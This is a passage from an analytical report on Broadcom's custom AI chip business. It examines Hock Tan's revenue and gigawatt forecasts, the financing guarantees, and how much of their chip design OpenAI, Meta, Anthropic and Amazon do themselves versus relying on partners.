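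The revenue forecasts are for Broadcom's financial years, which end around the beginning of November, so some chips that customers install in late 2027 will count towards 2028. As of 1 December, Broadcom had not yet reported its results for the 2026 financial year (EconoTimes, *Broadcom Shares Close at $327.08 Ahead of Dec. 9 Results*, 2026). Broadcom (2026) forecast total revenue of about $34.8 billion for the final quarter. Tan expected $21.7 billion of that to come from AI chips, which would bring AI chip revenue for the whole year to $58 billion. His later forecasts therefore assume that this revenue will double in 2027 and again in 2028.

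The agreement with Google lasts longest. Broadcom disclosed it on 6 April 2026 in a filing to investors that describes two contracts, one to develop and supply future generations of TPUs and another to supply networking and other components for Google's AI racks "through up to 2031". Reuters' *Broadcom signs long-term deal to develop Google's custom AI chips* (2026) applied that date to the chips too, but in the filing it may apply only to the components. The words "up to" also make 2031 the latest possible end, not a guaranteed one.

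### Contracts and "line of sight"

Tan's figures mix signed agreements with forecasts. For most of the capacity in 2028, he used the phrase "line of sight", meaning he can see how Broadcom would get the business. A customer can share its plans with a supplier and still be free to change them.

| Customer | What it has signed or ordered | What Tan expects |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Agreement on future TPUs, and on network parts up to 2031 | Tens of billions of dollars of TPUs a year |
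| Anthropic | About 3.5 GW from 2027 | 5 GW in 2027 and 10 GW in 2028 |
| OpenAI | 1.3 GW in 2027 | 1.3 GW in 2027 and over 5 GW in 2028 |
| Meta | 1 GW, with deliveries from the second half of 2027 | 3 GW through 2028 |
| Two others | Purchase orders of $6 billion | Growing shipments in 2027 |

Tan expects a little over 24 gigawatts in 2027 and 2028 for Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta combined. The agreements and orders in the middle column cover 5.8 gigawatts, about a quarter of that. If Anthropic has committed to the full 5 gigawatts Tan described in June, the share rises to 30%.

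Even the signed agreements have conditions. Broadcom wrote in the April filing that Anthropic's use of the 3.5 gigawatts would depend on Anthropic's continued commercial success. That is sensible for a young company whose revenue may not keep growing as fast as it has, but it means Broadcom could not rely on Anthropic to take the full amount if Anthropic's business did badly.

Broadcom's bookings show the same gap between agreements and orders. Tan reported in June that the company had booked more than $30 billion of AI chip orders in a single quarter, nearly three times the $10.8 billion it shipped. The quarter included April, when Broadcom announced its agreements with Google, Anthropic and Meta. But at Tan's $20–30 billion per gigawatt, Anthropic's 3.5 gigawatts alone would be worth at least $70 billion, so most of that agreement cannot have been in the bookings. Broadcom and its customers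 seem to agree on a programme first, and the customers place firm orders later, in parts.

On the same call, Harlan Sur, the JPMorgan analyst who had asked about customer-owned tooling in March, asked whether Broadcom's 18-month backlog of firm AI orders had grown to $200 billion or more, from the $73 billion Tan gave in December 2025. Tan did not confirm the figure, but repeated that revenue in 2027 would exceed $100 billion.

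Google has since changed its plans under a long-term agreement. On 20 November 2026, Ming-Chi Kuo, an analyst at TF International Securities, reported that Google had cut its 2027 plans for the Broadcom-designed TPU 8i by about a million chips, or about 20% of that year's shipments. Google expects to take more of MediaTek's version, the TPU 8t, but has not settled the details. The Chinese financial site Eastmoney (东方财富网) carried the report in *郭明錤：谷歌预计将调整TPU 8t与8i系列2027年出货比重* (2026). If each TPU 8i needed as much power as an installed Jalapeño, a million would need 1.25 gigawatts, nearly as much as OpenAI's whole order for 2027.

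Kuo links the change to Google's decision to give research on its most advanced models priority for computing capacity. If he is right, Google changed its plan because it needs a different mix of chips, rather than because Broadcom failed. Broadcom may not lose revenue, since Tan says other customers want more than it can supply. Still, Google changed a large part of its plan seven months after the agreement and less than three months after Tan's forecast. His forecasts for 2028 are further away and could change by more.

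When an analyst asked in June whether the agreement gave Broadcom a fixed share of Google's chips, Tan answered that Google had committed to a very large sum of money. He added that Broadcom would like to win every design but fully expected Google to have "some diversity of sources". So the agreement secures revenue for Broadcom but, by Tan's own account, not all of Google's future chips.

### How much is a gigawatt worth to Broadcom?

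Tan gives his customers' plans in gigawatts and his forecasts in dollars, so investors have tried to convert one into the other. Converting them is also a way to check whether the plans and forecasts are consistent.

In March an analyst estimated that Broadcom would earn about $20 billion for each gigawatt. In September Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, got a much lower figure. He added up the plans that Tan had just described and found roughly 10 gigawatts for 2027 and 20 for 2028. He then compared them with the revenue forecasts:

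$115 billion ÷ 10 GW = $11.5 billion per GW

$230 billion ÷ 20 GW = $11.5 billion per GW

Tan accepted the gigawatt count but did not accept that all of that capacity would be running on time. Before a customer can install chips, it needs land, a power supply and a finished building, which take longer to arrange than the chips do. Tan said that he and his customers study the sites together, and that his forecast includes only what he judges they can realistically use. The gigawatt figure therefore covers everything his customers wanted for the two years, while the dollar figure covers only what Broadcom was confident of shipping in that time.

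Dividing a cautious revenue forecast by an ambitious building plan understates the revenue per gigawatt. Suppose customers plan 10 gigawatts for 2027 but have buildings ready for only 5, and Broadcom earns $115 billion from those 5. It would then earn $23 billion per gigawatt, twice Rasgon's figure. Revenue from the other 5 gigawatts would come later.

At the end of the call, Tan gave his own estimate of $20–30 billion per gigawatt. He expects it to hold because the higher price of each new chip offsets the smaller number that a gigawatt can run. At about 800,000 Jalapeño chips per gigawatt, that range works out to $25,000–37,500 per chip, including Broadcom's share of the network.

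The first deal under Broadcom's new financing scheme is a rough check on this. It raised $35 billion for one gigawatt at Anthropic. Broadcom's chips are only part of the computing equipment that money pays for, so $20–30 billion for Broadcom is plausible. If Broadcom received $11.5 billion, two-thirds of the money would have to go on something else.

But Tan's range creates a problem for his other figures. His forecasts for 2027 and 2028 add up to $345 billion. At $20 billion per gigawatt, that would pay for about 17 gigawatts, and at $30 billion for 11.5. Either way, a large part of the 30 gigawatts in his customers' plans would be left over:

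| Broadcom's revenue per gigawatt | Gigawatts covered by $345 billion | Share of the planned 30 GW |
|---|---|---|
| $11.5 billion | 30 | 100% |
| $20 billion | 17 | 58% |
| $30 billion | 11.5 | 38% |

The true number could be even lower, since the $345 billion includes switches for AI firms that do not buy Broadcom's XPUs. Tan said only that customers would install "somewhat less" than 30 gigawatts, and half that amount is a good deal less. His revenue forecast may be very cautious, as he told analysts that he tries to be conservative because they always raise his numbers. He may also expect long construction delays, or a gigawatt may bring in less revenue than he thinks. His public figures are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

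Tan also used Rasgon's low figure to support his case. Rasgon had mentioned that a competitor, presumably Nvidia, suggested about $40 billion per gigawatt (the transcript marks the number as uncertain). Tan replied that this proved his point, because an XPU costs less than half as much as a GPU. By Tan's own estimate, however, Broadcom's price would be between half and three-quarters of $40 billion. The saving may still be large, but "less than half" depends on Rasgon's figure for Broadcom, which is too low for the reason Tan had just given.

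The gigawatts are much less certain than the revenue, which is the main result for the question of whether customers depend on Broadcom. Tan is fairly confident that he will sell $345 billion of chips, but less confident that his customers will have somewhere to put 30 gigawatts of them. It would be inaccurate to report that Anthropic "has ordered" 10 gigawatts for 2028, because that is a plan that still needs buildings, electricity and money.

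### Who pays for the chips?

Google and Meta can pay for their chips from their own businesses. Tan said in September that four of his six customers were secure enough to do so, and that Broadcom was arranging finance for the other two, Anthropic and OpenAI. These two account for about 21 of the 30 gigawatts that his customers plan for 2027 and 2028.

Under AI XPV, the scheme with Apollo and Blackstone, the investors finance the equipment. Thuener said this would help the labs cover the gap between the cash they have now and the large sums they must spend before a data centre earns anything. The partners closed the first tranche, the $35 billion for Anthropic, in June 2026.

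They intend to finance more than 20 gigawatts by the end of 2028. That is nearly all the capacity Tan expects the two labs to install by then: 16 gigawatts at Anthropic, including 1 in 2026, and over 6 at OpenAI. If every gigawatt cost as much as the first, 20 would cost $700 billion. When an analyst asked whether the scheme would pay for most or all of the capacity planned for 2028, Thuener answered that the labs would seek money from many sources and that Broadcom would decide case by case whether to help. Tan added that Anthropic's planned public share sale would change its credit standing. The labs therefore still have to find much of the money for 2028.

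Broadcom does not lend the money itself, but its guarantees of the equipment's later value could still cost it a lot. If Broadcom guaranteed a value of $10 billion, for example, and the equipment turned out to be worth $6 billion, it would owe the investors $4 billion. AI chips lose value quickly when better ones appear, so investors have good reason to worry about this risk.

Thuener called the guarantees "modest". The reported maximum exposure on the first tranche is about $29 billion, or 83% of the $35 billion raised. That is more than the $24 billion in cash that Broadcom held at the end of the quarter, though Broadcom generates about $24 billion every two quarters. Broadcom would owe the maximum only if the equipment lost nearly all its value and the other protections failed. But if it gave similar guarantees on all 20 gigawatts, its exposure would reach $580 billion. Thuener said that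 each deal would have different terms, so this figure only indicates how much the terms could matter.

The scheme could be called circular, because Broadcom uses its own financial strength to help customers buy its chips. According to Thuener, Apollo, Blackstone and the other investors assess the deals independently and put their own money at risk. This partly answers the objection, since they would be unlikely to do so if they thought the labs had no real use for the chips. Tan compared the labs to two geniuses in Outer Mongolia who need help to go to college, and said the labs could earn $30 billion a year from each gigawatt. If he is right, the equipment could pay for itself in a few years, even after running costs.

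However, the guarantee makes the arrangement partly circular again. The more risk Broadcom takes, the weaker the investors' willingness to pay is as evidence of the chips' value. The financing also makes it harder to infer the labs' engineering ability from their orders. A lab that completed its own chip and went directly to a foundry would have to raise the money without Broadcom's guarantee or persuade another company to provide one. Anthropic and OpenAI might therefore choose Broadcom partly because it helps them pay, which would be a good reason to stay even if they could do the design work themselves.

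Vivek Arya raised a related doubt in September. AI labs often rent land, power and buildings from cloud companies, some of which have ties to Nvidia, so he asked how free the labs were to choose their own chips. Tan agreed that they depended on others in the short term, but said they would run their own data centres in the long term. Arya was asking about orders Broadcom could lose, but his point also applies to orders it wins. When a lab's choice depends on who finances or houses the equipment, its order is weaker evidence of which chip, or which way of making chips, it would prefer.

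### From large orders to dependence

Google and Meta know the market well and are spending their own money, so their orders are good evidence that they prefer Broadcom's chips to today's alternatives. The orders don't show whether customers could do without Broadcom.

Anthropic accounts for 15 of the 30 planned gigawatts, and those are for Google's TPUs, so half of the total is not direct evidence on whether AI firms can build their own chips at scale. Anthropic's purchases show that it wants a lot of computing capacity and is content to get it from an existing chip. They don't show whether it would succeed with a chip of its own.

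The dates are also a problem for the argument. An AI firm that began work on its own chips without a partner now would still need to buy chips until 2030, and it would have good reason to order them from Broadcom. Its orders for 2027 and 2028 could be the same as those of a customer that planned to stay permanently. Only the agreement with Google may extend far enough to show whether the customer plans to stay, and it allows for other suppliers.

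Reserved supply is a more serious obstacle. If Broadcom has already claimed a large part of the advanced wafers, HBM and substrates for 2028, a firm that wants to make its own chip that year has to compete for what remains. The orders would then help cause the dependence that Tan sees in them. His forecast could come true for this reason alone, even if some of his customers could complete a design.

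However, this advantage lasts only as long as the shortage and the reservations do. Broadcom reserves parts based on its customers' plans, and a foundry or memory manufacturer would presumably be glad to take a commitment directly from a company as large as Google or Meta. Tan said in September that Broadcom does not necessarily supply the ordinary memory for AI servers, which is also scarce, and that customers have to secure it themselves. A customer could start reserving parts for 2030 while Broadcom still supplied its chips for 2028.

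Defenders of Tan's view can reply that firms with this much money at stake would leave Broadcom if they could. At Tan's prices, OpenAI's 1.3 gigawatts in 2027 will bring Broadcom $26–39 billion. If OpenAI could save a tenth of that by doing Broadcom's work itself, it would have about $3–4 billion a year to spend on engineers. The other large customers have similar reasons to try. None of the four has announced that it will stop using Broadcom, and three have agreed on several more generations of chips.

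This reply has some merit, but it leaves out the cost of delay. Tan estimates that a lab can earn $30 billion a year from a gigawatt of capacity. If the lab's own chip arrived six months late, it would lose about $15 billion in revenue for each gigawatt left empty, which is at least half of what it would have paid Broadcom for that gigawatt's chips. A lab could therefore have the ability to leave Broadcom and expect to save a lot of money, but still stay because it could not afford a delay.

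The calculation relies on Tan's estimate of the labs' revenue and ignores what a lab would save on electricity and staff while it waited. It also assumes that the building is ready. If the building is late, as Tan expects many to be, the lab can wait for its own chip at no extra cost. But while computing capacity is scarce, customers pay for certainty, and Broadcom can offer more of it than a new internal team can. This supports Tan's prediction that they will stay for now, but gives much less support to the idea that they have no choice. Their reason to stay would weaken if chips became easier to get.

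The reply is strongest for Google. Tan says Google has been working on XPUs for ten years, so it has had far more time to learn than OpenAI or Meta, and it has never been short of money. If an AI firm could easily take over the last steps of chip design, Google should have done so by now. Instead, it signed a new long-term agreement with Broadcom in April 2026. Of all the orders, this one is the best evidence for Tan's claim, although Google might also have stayed because Broadcom's price was acceptable and Google's engineers had more valuable things to do.

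## How much of their chips do OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic design themselves?

OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic account for about four-fifths of the capacity that Tan's customers plan for 2027 and 2028. How these three divide the engineering with Broadcom should show whether AI firms are learning to do Broadcom's work. OpenAI did the core design of its Jalapeño chip and left most of the later stages to Broadcom. Meta has designed processors for longer and also uses Broadcom. Anthropic buys a chip that Google designed, and began assembling its own chip team only in 2026.

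### OpenAI's part in Jalapeño

OpenAI brought in Broadcom in 2024, according to Liu's article in The Information, *Anthropic in Talks With Samsung to Manufacture Custom AI Chip*. Richard Ho, who had worked on Google's TPUs, leads OpenAI's hardware programme. Reuters reported in February 2025 that his team had doubled within months to 40 people. Counting back nine months from the tape-out in November 2025, detailed design began at about that time, so OpenAI started it with a very small team. The company has presumably hired more engineers since, but it doesn't give a number in its two announcements about Jalapeño.

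Those engineers decided how the chip would divide its area and power between calculation, memory and communication. They worked from OpenAI's plans for future models and from its kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's calculations on a chip. They also write the chip's software. OpenAI reported that by August 2026 they had made three open models that were not in the original production plan run fast on Jalapeño within two months. A design partner could not easily do this part of the work, because it does not know which models OpenAI will be running in two years.

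OpenAI and Broadcom describe the rest of the work differently. In its June 2026 announcement, OpenAI wrote that it had designed the chip "from scratch" and that Broadcom and Celestica were helping to "industrialize" it. In the same announcement, Tan spoke of "co-developing our industry-leading silicon directly with OpenAI". Axios reported that OpenAI had developed the chip "with some help from Broadcom", which understates Broadcom's work on physical design, high-speed connections and managing production.

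"From scratch" is probably accurate for the architecture but not for every circuit. Wong and colleagues estimate that only 20–30% of the logic in a typical custom chip is new. Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor* suggests that the companies may have finished quickly partly because Broadcom reuses its own logic in different customers' chips. If so, some of the speed that OpenAI advertises comes from Broadcom's existing logic, which OpenAI could not take with it if it left.

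Tom's Hardware puts the usual time to design such a chip at one and a half to two years. OpenAI's nine months is half of that or less, and the company believes it is the fastest development of any advanced chip of this kind. Counted from OpenAI's first hiring, the project took 16 months to reach tape-out, which is still between a tenth and a third shorter than usual, even though the team was new.

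The summary of OpenAI's June announcement gives nine months as the time from design "to production", but the body shows that this period ended at tape-out. By June 2026, engineering samples were running models in the laboratory, including GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, at the intended speed and power. Tan later told investors that Broadcom had shipped Jalapeño during the quarter that ended in early August. Those first shipments came about 15 to 18 months after detailed design began and about two years after the project started.

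OpenAI was still qualifying its Jalapeño chip for production on 25 August, so quantities were probably small. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Broadcom unveil Jalapeño, a custom chip built for LLM inference* reports that Microsoft, which runs data centres for OpenAI, is likely to buy 40% of the chips. If that share applied to the whole 2027 deployment, Microsoft would buy about 400,000 chips.

OpenAI cannot use Jalapeño to train new models, and Ho told Axios that the company would still need Nvidia, AMD and others (*OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance*, 2026).

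### How good is the chip?

OpenAI published its first measurements in August 2026. It used InferenceX, a public benchmark from SemiAnalysis that measures the whole process of answering a request. Each test used prompts of about 8,000 tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and answers of about 1,000. OpenAI compared Jalapeño with two versions of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell, the GB200 and the newer GB300:

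| Model | Nvidia system | Tokens per second per kilowatt, Jalapeño and Nvidia | Time to complete a request, Jalapeño and Nvidia | Shortest time between tokens, Jalapeño and Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | GB200 | 85,448 and 44,960 | 1.03 s and 1.80 s | 0.69 ms and 1.87 ms |
| DeepSeek R1 | GB300 | 19,641 and 11,781 | 1.65 s and 5.99 s | 1.43 ms and 5.90 ms |
| Kimi K2.5 | GB300 | 18,195 and 11,862 | 1.56 s and 5.31 s | 1.44 ms and 5.48 ms |

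Jalapeño did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per kilowatt at its peak and finished a request 1.7 to 3.6 times as fast. Its lead in work per kilowatt was smallest on Kimi K2.5, the largest of the three models. OpenAI says the lead grew again on its own most advanced models, but gave no figures for those.

OpenAI also published some much larger ratios, including one of 104 for DeepSeek R1. That ratio compares each system's total output at the fastest speed the GB300 could respond to a single user. A GPU system pushed to that speed serves very few users at once, so its total output falls sharply. The ratio matters for products that need extremely quick answers, but the peak throughput figures are more relevant to a company that mostly serves ordinary requests.

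The results per kilowatt also hide a difference in the size of the chips. OpenAI divided each system's output by the power rating of its chips: 700 watts for Jalapeño, 1,200 for the GB200 and 1,400 for the GB300. Multiplying by those ratings gives the output of each chip:

| Model | Jalapeño, tokens per second per chip | Nvidia, tokens per second per chip | Jalapeño as a share of Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
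| GPT-OSS 120B | 59,800 | 54,000 | 111% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 13,700 | 16,500 | 83% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 12,700 | 16,600 | 77% |

On the two larger models, a Jalapeño does less work than an Nvidia chip but has half the power rating. For a lab that is short of electricity, the right measure is work per watt, which Tan used in March when he argued that a "good enough" chip would lose.

A data centre has to power more than the chips, however. An installed Jalapeño needs about 1.25 kilowatts in all, which is 1.8 times its rating. Its 1.5-fold lead on Kimi K2.5 would stay the same only if a GB300 system also needed 1.8 times its chips' rating, or 2.5 kilowatts per GPU. If the system needed 2 kilowatts per GPU, the lead would shrink to about 1.2-fold. The B0 version's gain of about 25% in performance per watt should offset part of any such loss.

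OpenAI ran these tests on its own product and chose what to publish. But anyone can inspect the benchmark, and Shan and colleagues, who work for the firm that maintains it, tested early samples of the chip themselves in OpenAI's laboratory. The results are good evidence that Jalapeño is competitive with the GPUs OpenAI could buy in the summer of 2026.

OpenAI's published comparison is weaker evidence about 2027, when the company will install most of its Jalapeños. By then the chip will be competing with Nvidia's next generation, Vera Rubin, which the comparison leaves out. Tan told investors in September that Jalapeño outperformed Grace Blackwell. StatementDog's transcript also quotes him as saying that, on OpenAI's own workloads, Jalapeño is comparable to "very robust GPUs", which may be a mishearing of "Vera Rubin GPUs". If Tan did claim that Jalapeño matches Vera Rubin, he gave no measurements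 to support the claim.

### Does it cost less than half as much as a GPU?

OpenAI published no prices for Jalapeño. In September, Tan said that an XPU costs "less than half" as much as a GPU, in reply to Stacy Rasgon's comparison of revenue per gigawatt. Rasgon put the competitor's figure at about $40 billion, and Tan estimated Broadcom's at $20–30 billion, which is 50% to 75% of that.

His claim looks better if the comparison is per unit of work. Suppose a gigawatt of Jalapeños does 1.5 times as much work as a gigawatt of GPUs. The cost per unit of work, relative to the GPU, is then:

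($20 billion ÷ $40 billion) ÷ 1.5 = 33%

($30 billion ÷ $40 billion) ÷ 1.5 = 50%

With a lead of only 1.2, the range becomes 42% to 63%. "Less than half" is possible for OpenAI's inference, but it depends on how much power the complete systems need and which end of Tan's price range applies. The two revenue figures may not cover the same equipment, because Nvidia also sells host processors and complete racks. The calculation also leaves out what OpenAI pays its own chip designers and programmers, a cost that GPU buyers mostly avoid.

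### The next two generations

OpenAI is developing two successors to Jalapeño with Broadcom. Tan said in September 2026 that the second-generation chip was approaching tape-out and that work on the third had begun. If the second chip reached tape-out at the end of 2026 and then took as long as Jalapeño to enter use, OpenAI could start using it in early 2028. This fits Tan's expectation that OpenAI will install both Jalapeño and the second chip that year.

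OpenAI describes the whole series as combining accelerators it designs with Broadcom's silicon implementation, networking and connectivity. It has not announced plans to take over any of the later stages in the second or third generation, as might be expected of a firm that meant to do without Broadcom. On these plans, OpenAI will reach 2028 without having taken a chip through physical design and production by itself.

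### Meta's longer history

Meta introduced its first MTIA chip in May 2023, well before OpenAI had a chip programme of any size. It designed the chip for recommendation models, which choose the posts and advertisements that people see on Facebook and Instagram. The first MTIA was rated at only 25 watts, and the second, announced in April 2024, at 90 watts. Both were much smaller projects than Jalapeño, for a narrower task that Meta understood better than any chip supplier did.

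Reuters reported in March 2025 that Meta had cancelled an earlier inference chip after a disappointing small-scale trial and had instead ordered billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia GPUs in 2022. This is close to what Tan described in March 2026, a chip that works but not well enough for its owner to deploy it in volume. The cancellation delayed Meta's chip programme but did not end it. According to the same report, Meta began using an MTIA chip for recommendations in 2024 and was testing one for training by early 2025.

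Doubts returned in early 2026, when reports suggested that Meta was cutting back MTIA. Tan replied that the programme was "alive and well". He had shareholders to reassure, but he also had unusually good information, having joined Meta's board in 2024. The reports and his reply could both be true, since Meta could drop its most difficult chip and continue with the others.

Meta gave a more specific answer the following week, when it published plans for four generations of its MTIA chips, the 300, 400, 450 and 500. In April it agreed to take the first gigawatt of chips under its expanded partnership with Broadcom. In September, according to StatementDog's transcript, Tan said Broadcom would deliver three generations of MTIA between then and the end of 2027. He expected production shipments of a version for inference and recommendation to begin in the quarter that ended on 1 November, and Broadcom's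 results on 9 December should show whether they did. The programme has clearly survived, but it is harder to judge whether it is as ambitious as Meta once intended, because neither Tan nor Meta has compared the present plans with the earlier ones.

Three generations in 16 months means a new chip about every five months. A foundry needs three to four months just to process the wafers, so Meta and Broadcom have to work on several chips at once and reuse much of each design in the next. A respin takes about six months, so it could delay one generation until after its successor was due. To keep up this pace without a partner, Meta would need several physical design and testing teams working in parallel. This schedule makes Broadcom harder to replace than it would be if Meta released a single large chip every two years.

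The division of work on MTIA is less well documented than that on Jalapeño. Meta sets the requirements, designs the architecture and writes the software, while Broadcom develops the chips with Meta and delivers them. Meta's engineers have more experience than OpenAI's, including running their own chips in a working service, which OpenAI had not begun to do as of August 2026.

Meta has also tried to buy design experience. Reuters reported in September 2025 that it was acquiring Rivos, a California start-up developing its own AI processors. A start-up that sells chips has to get them through the later stages of design somehow, so its engineers may know parts of the process that Meta has left to Broadcom. Meta could use them to take over some of that work or to design more chips for Broadcom to complete. The second seems more likely for now, given the three generations due by the end of 2027.

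Meta may also be looking for a second manufacturer. *Samsung-Foundry*, a July 2026 report by Schilling for the German site Hardwareluxx, linked Samsung with producing and packaging chips for both Meta and Anthropic. Changing foundries would make Meta less dependent on TSMC but would not by itself reduce Broadcom's role.

### Anthropic buys Google's chip

Broadcom supplies Anthropic with Google's TPUs. In 2026 it has been delivering Ironwood, the seventh generation, and it will deliver the TPU 8i next. Google owns both the architecture and the software, according to Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom expands Anthropic deal to 3.5GW of Google TPU capacity from 2027*. Tan counts Anthropic among Broadcom's six XPU customers and expects it to become the largest in 2027, which gives a misleading idea of what Anthropic designs.

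Google was therefore the customer whose workloads shaped this XPU. For Anthropic, buying it is more like buying a GPU, since someone else has already designed the processor. Anthropic can adapt its models and software to the TPU, and a buyer of its size can presumably influence what Google builds next, but neither amounts to designing a chip.

Anthropic also uses Amazon's Trainium chips. Amazon remains its main partner for cloud computing and training, and Tom's Hardware reports that the TPUs are in addition to that arrangement. A company that already runs its models on several kinds of chip can add another with less disruption than one whose software works on only one kind. It also has less need to add another, because it can make its suppliers compete for its business.

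### From no chip team to a first design

In April 2026 Anthropic had no chip team or design. NDTV carried a report, based on three unnamed sources, that the company was considering its own processor because AI chips were scarce, but might still decide only to buy chips. By early July it had begun work and held talks with Samsung about manufacturing. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic is in talks with Samsung to manufacture a custom AI chip* that the company had not yet decided what the chip was for or how powerful it should be, and could still drop it.

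Anthropic confirmed on 5 August that it plans to design its own chip. The Standard's *Anthropic to build in-house chip design team for Claude, hire engineers* reports that the company was looking for engineers to design chips and AI models together, so that its Claude models would run faster and more efficiently. Anthropic called this the latest step in a "multi-chip strategy", which implies that it will use its own chip alongside the ones it buys. Martindale's *Anthropic co-designing custom AI inference chips to bypass costly Nvidia GPUs* (2026) says the chip is for inference, like Jalapeño. SiliconANGLE's *Confirming rumors, Anthropic reveals plan to develop custom chip* (2026) adds that Anthropic intends to use Claude to help check the design.

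Anthropic's job advertisement gives a better idea of its chip team than the announcement does. It offered $320,000 to $485,000 a year to people who had personally helped to finish and ship a chip, and it asked for experience in verification. The Next Web's *Anthropic confirmed it is designing custom chips for Claude* quotes the advertisement as asking for somebody who could make important decisions "without a large organization behind them". Anthropic would have little use for such people if it planned only to hand over a list of requirements and wait for the chips. It seems to want engineers who can judge a partner's work, and perhaps do some of it.

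Anthropic has already hired at least one chip engineer from OpenAI. Clive Chan, who describes himself as the second hardware employee in OpenAI's chip programme, moved to Anthropic before the August announcement. In his post announcing the move, he wrote that he did not think there was "a better chip design team anywhere" than the one he was leaving, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic poaches OpenAI's second-ever chip engineer as both companies race toward IPOs*. His move shows one way the talent shortage Tan describes can ease. Each new chip programme at an AI lab trains people whom another lab can hire, although the first lab loses them.

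Still, Anthropic's team reportedly had only 15 people in November, fewer than half as many as OpenAI had when detailed work on Jalapeño began. That month Anthropic was also promoting Claude's chip design skills to prospective investors, according to The Information's *Anthropic Touts Claude’s Chip Design Skills to IPO Investors*. Even with whatever help Claude provides, 15 people using the methods that OpenAI and Broadcom used cannot do everything a design partner does for a leading AI chip.

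### Samsung makes the chip, but who designs it?

Anthropic was apparently looking for a chip design partner at the same time as a manufacturer, which suggests that its talks with Samsung were not a first step towards customer-owned tooling. TrendForce's *Anthropic Reportedly Eyes Custom AI Chip* (2026) cites a July report by Yonhap, a South Korean news agency, that Anthropic was considering Samsung's 2-nanometre process and advanced packaging, and was also talking to several chip design companies. Anthropic had not begun detailed design.

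Broadcom then made its own agreement with Samsung. Leong (2026), in *Samsung Wins $200 Billion Broadcom Contract For 2nm AI Chips*, reported in late July that it was worth $200 billion and would run through 2030. A chip from Samsung's 2-nanometre production lines can therefore still be a Broadcom chip, so knowing that Samsung makes an AI firm's chip isn't enough to tell whether the firm has a partner.

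In October, Design & Reuse's *Samsung Foundry to Manufacture Anthropic AI ASIC on 2 nm Node*, which reproduces a story from the hardware site TechPowerUp, named Broadcom as the partner, handling both the design and the implementation. It describes an initial run of about 200,000 chips. Each would be rated at 1,300 watts and carry 192 or 288 gigabytes of HBM3E, an older generation of memory than HBM4.

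Neither Anthropic nor Broadcom appears to have confirmed this, and the specifications are surprisingly detailed for a project that had no settled purpose in July. They may be early targets, or Broadcom may be adapting an existing design. The claim that Broadcom is designing the chip also fits poorly with Anthropic's announcement that its engineers would help design it. Most likely, Anthropic's small team sets the requirements and works on the architecture while Broadcom does most of the rest. If so, Anthropic is contributing less to its first chip than OpenAI did to Jalapeño.

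The reported quantity of 200,000 chips would pass the threshold that Tan set in March. At their rated power, the chips would need 260 megawatts, or about 460 if the rest of the system added as much as it does for Jalapeño. That is between 5% and 9% of the TPU capacity that Tan expects Anthropic to install in 2027. With an order of this size, Anthropic could test a chip in real use and still have enough computing power if it abandoned the chip.

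Timing is another reason to expect Anthropic to keep buying TPUs. If Anthropic started in the summer of 2026 and kept to OpenAI's pace, it would reach tape-out in late 2027 and volume production in the second half of 2029. It could go faster by adapting an existing design, but the chip would probably still contribute little to the 10 gigawatts planned for 2028.

### How far is each firm from customer-owned tooling?

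None of the three has reached customer-owned tooling, and none has announced a date for it. They are at different distances from it:

| | What it designs | Who completes the design | Position at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, current chips | Its models and software | Google and Broadcom, for the TPU | Buys a finished chip |
| Anthropic, planned chip | Requirements and probably part of the architecture | Reportedly Broadcom | Early stage of designing an XPU with a partner |
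| OpenAI | Architecture, core logic and software | Broadcom | Designs an XPU with a partner |
| Meta | Architecture and software, over several generations | Broadcom | Designs an XPU with a partner, and may be buying later-stage skills |

OpenAI's chip is the strongest evidence against Tan's main claim, that AI firms cannot design competitive chips. A team of about 40 people began detailed design in early 2025, and 18 months later its chip did more work per watt than Nvidia's best available product. This also weakens Tan's claim that chip designers are hard to attract. But OpenAI's case gives some support to his claim about volume, because the company had money, good engineers and strong reasons to want independence, yet still left production to Broadcom for three generations in a row.

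Meta is the most plausible candidate of the three to move away from Broadcom gradually. It has had the most practice designing chips, its recommendation models could run on a smaller and simpler chip than a language model needs, and it has reportedly bought a company that has chip designers. It could try to complete one modest MTIA chip by itself while Broadcom continued with the larger ones. So far, however, it has committed to more generations with Broadcom. Its cancelled chip is also the best example among the three firms of the gap Tan described between a working chip and a useful one.

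Anthropic's new chip project is more informative than its TPU orders because Anthropic could choose a different foundry, and could change design partners or work without one. If the October report is right, it changed the foundry and kept Broadcom. That would fit Tan's forecast that AI firms will not replace Broadcom for many years. It would fit equally well with a new team that wants its first chip to work and has put off deciding whether to work without Broadcom.

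## Has any AI firm produced its own chips in volume without Broadcom?

Amazon has produced its own AI chips in volume without Broadcom. By February 2026 it had received 1.4 million Trainium2 processors, 14 times the lowest number that fits Tan's "hundreds of thousands". But Amazon had help from Marvell and Alchip, which offer some of the same design services as Broadcom. Whether Trainium also shows that an AI firm can do without any design partner depends on how the three companies divided the work.

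### Who designs Trainium?

Amazon's chip designers work at Annapurna Labs, an Israeli start-up that Amazon bought for $350 million in 2015. At its laboratory in Austin, Texas, engineers started up chips on test boards, adjusted components under a microscope and stress-tested servers (Fortune, 2025). Annapurna also designs Amazon's Graviton general-purpose processors, now in their fifth generation, and its Nitro network cards, now in their seventh. It therefore has far more production experience than the chip team at OpenAI or Anthropic.

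Patel, Nishball and Chu (2025), in *AWS Trainium3 Deep Dive*, traced which companies worked on each generation. (AWS is Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business.)

| | Trainium2 | Trainium3 | Trainium4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available | December 2024 | December 2025 | Second half of 2027 |
| Architecture and logic | Annapurna | Annapurna | Annapurna |
| Physical design and package | Marvell, with help from Alchip on the package | Alchip | Alchip leads, with other design companies |
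| Links between chips | Some circuits from Marvell | SerDes licensed from Synopsys | UALink in one version, Nvidia's NVLink in another |
| HBM | Samsung | SK Hynix and Micron | HBM4 |

Considering design alone, Amazon's arrangement resembles OpenAI's, but with a different partner. Amazon's Annapurna writes the chip's logic, and Alchip, a Taiwanese design company, turns it into a layout.

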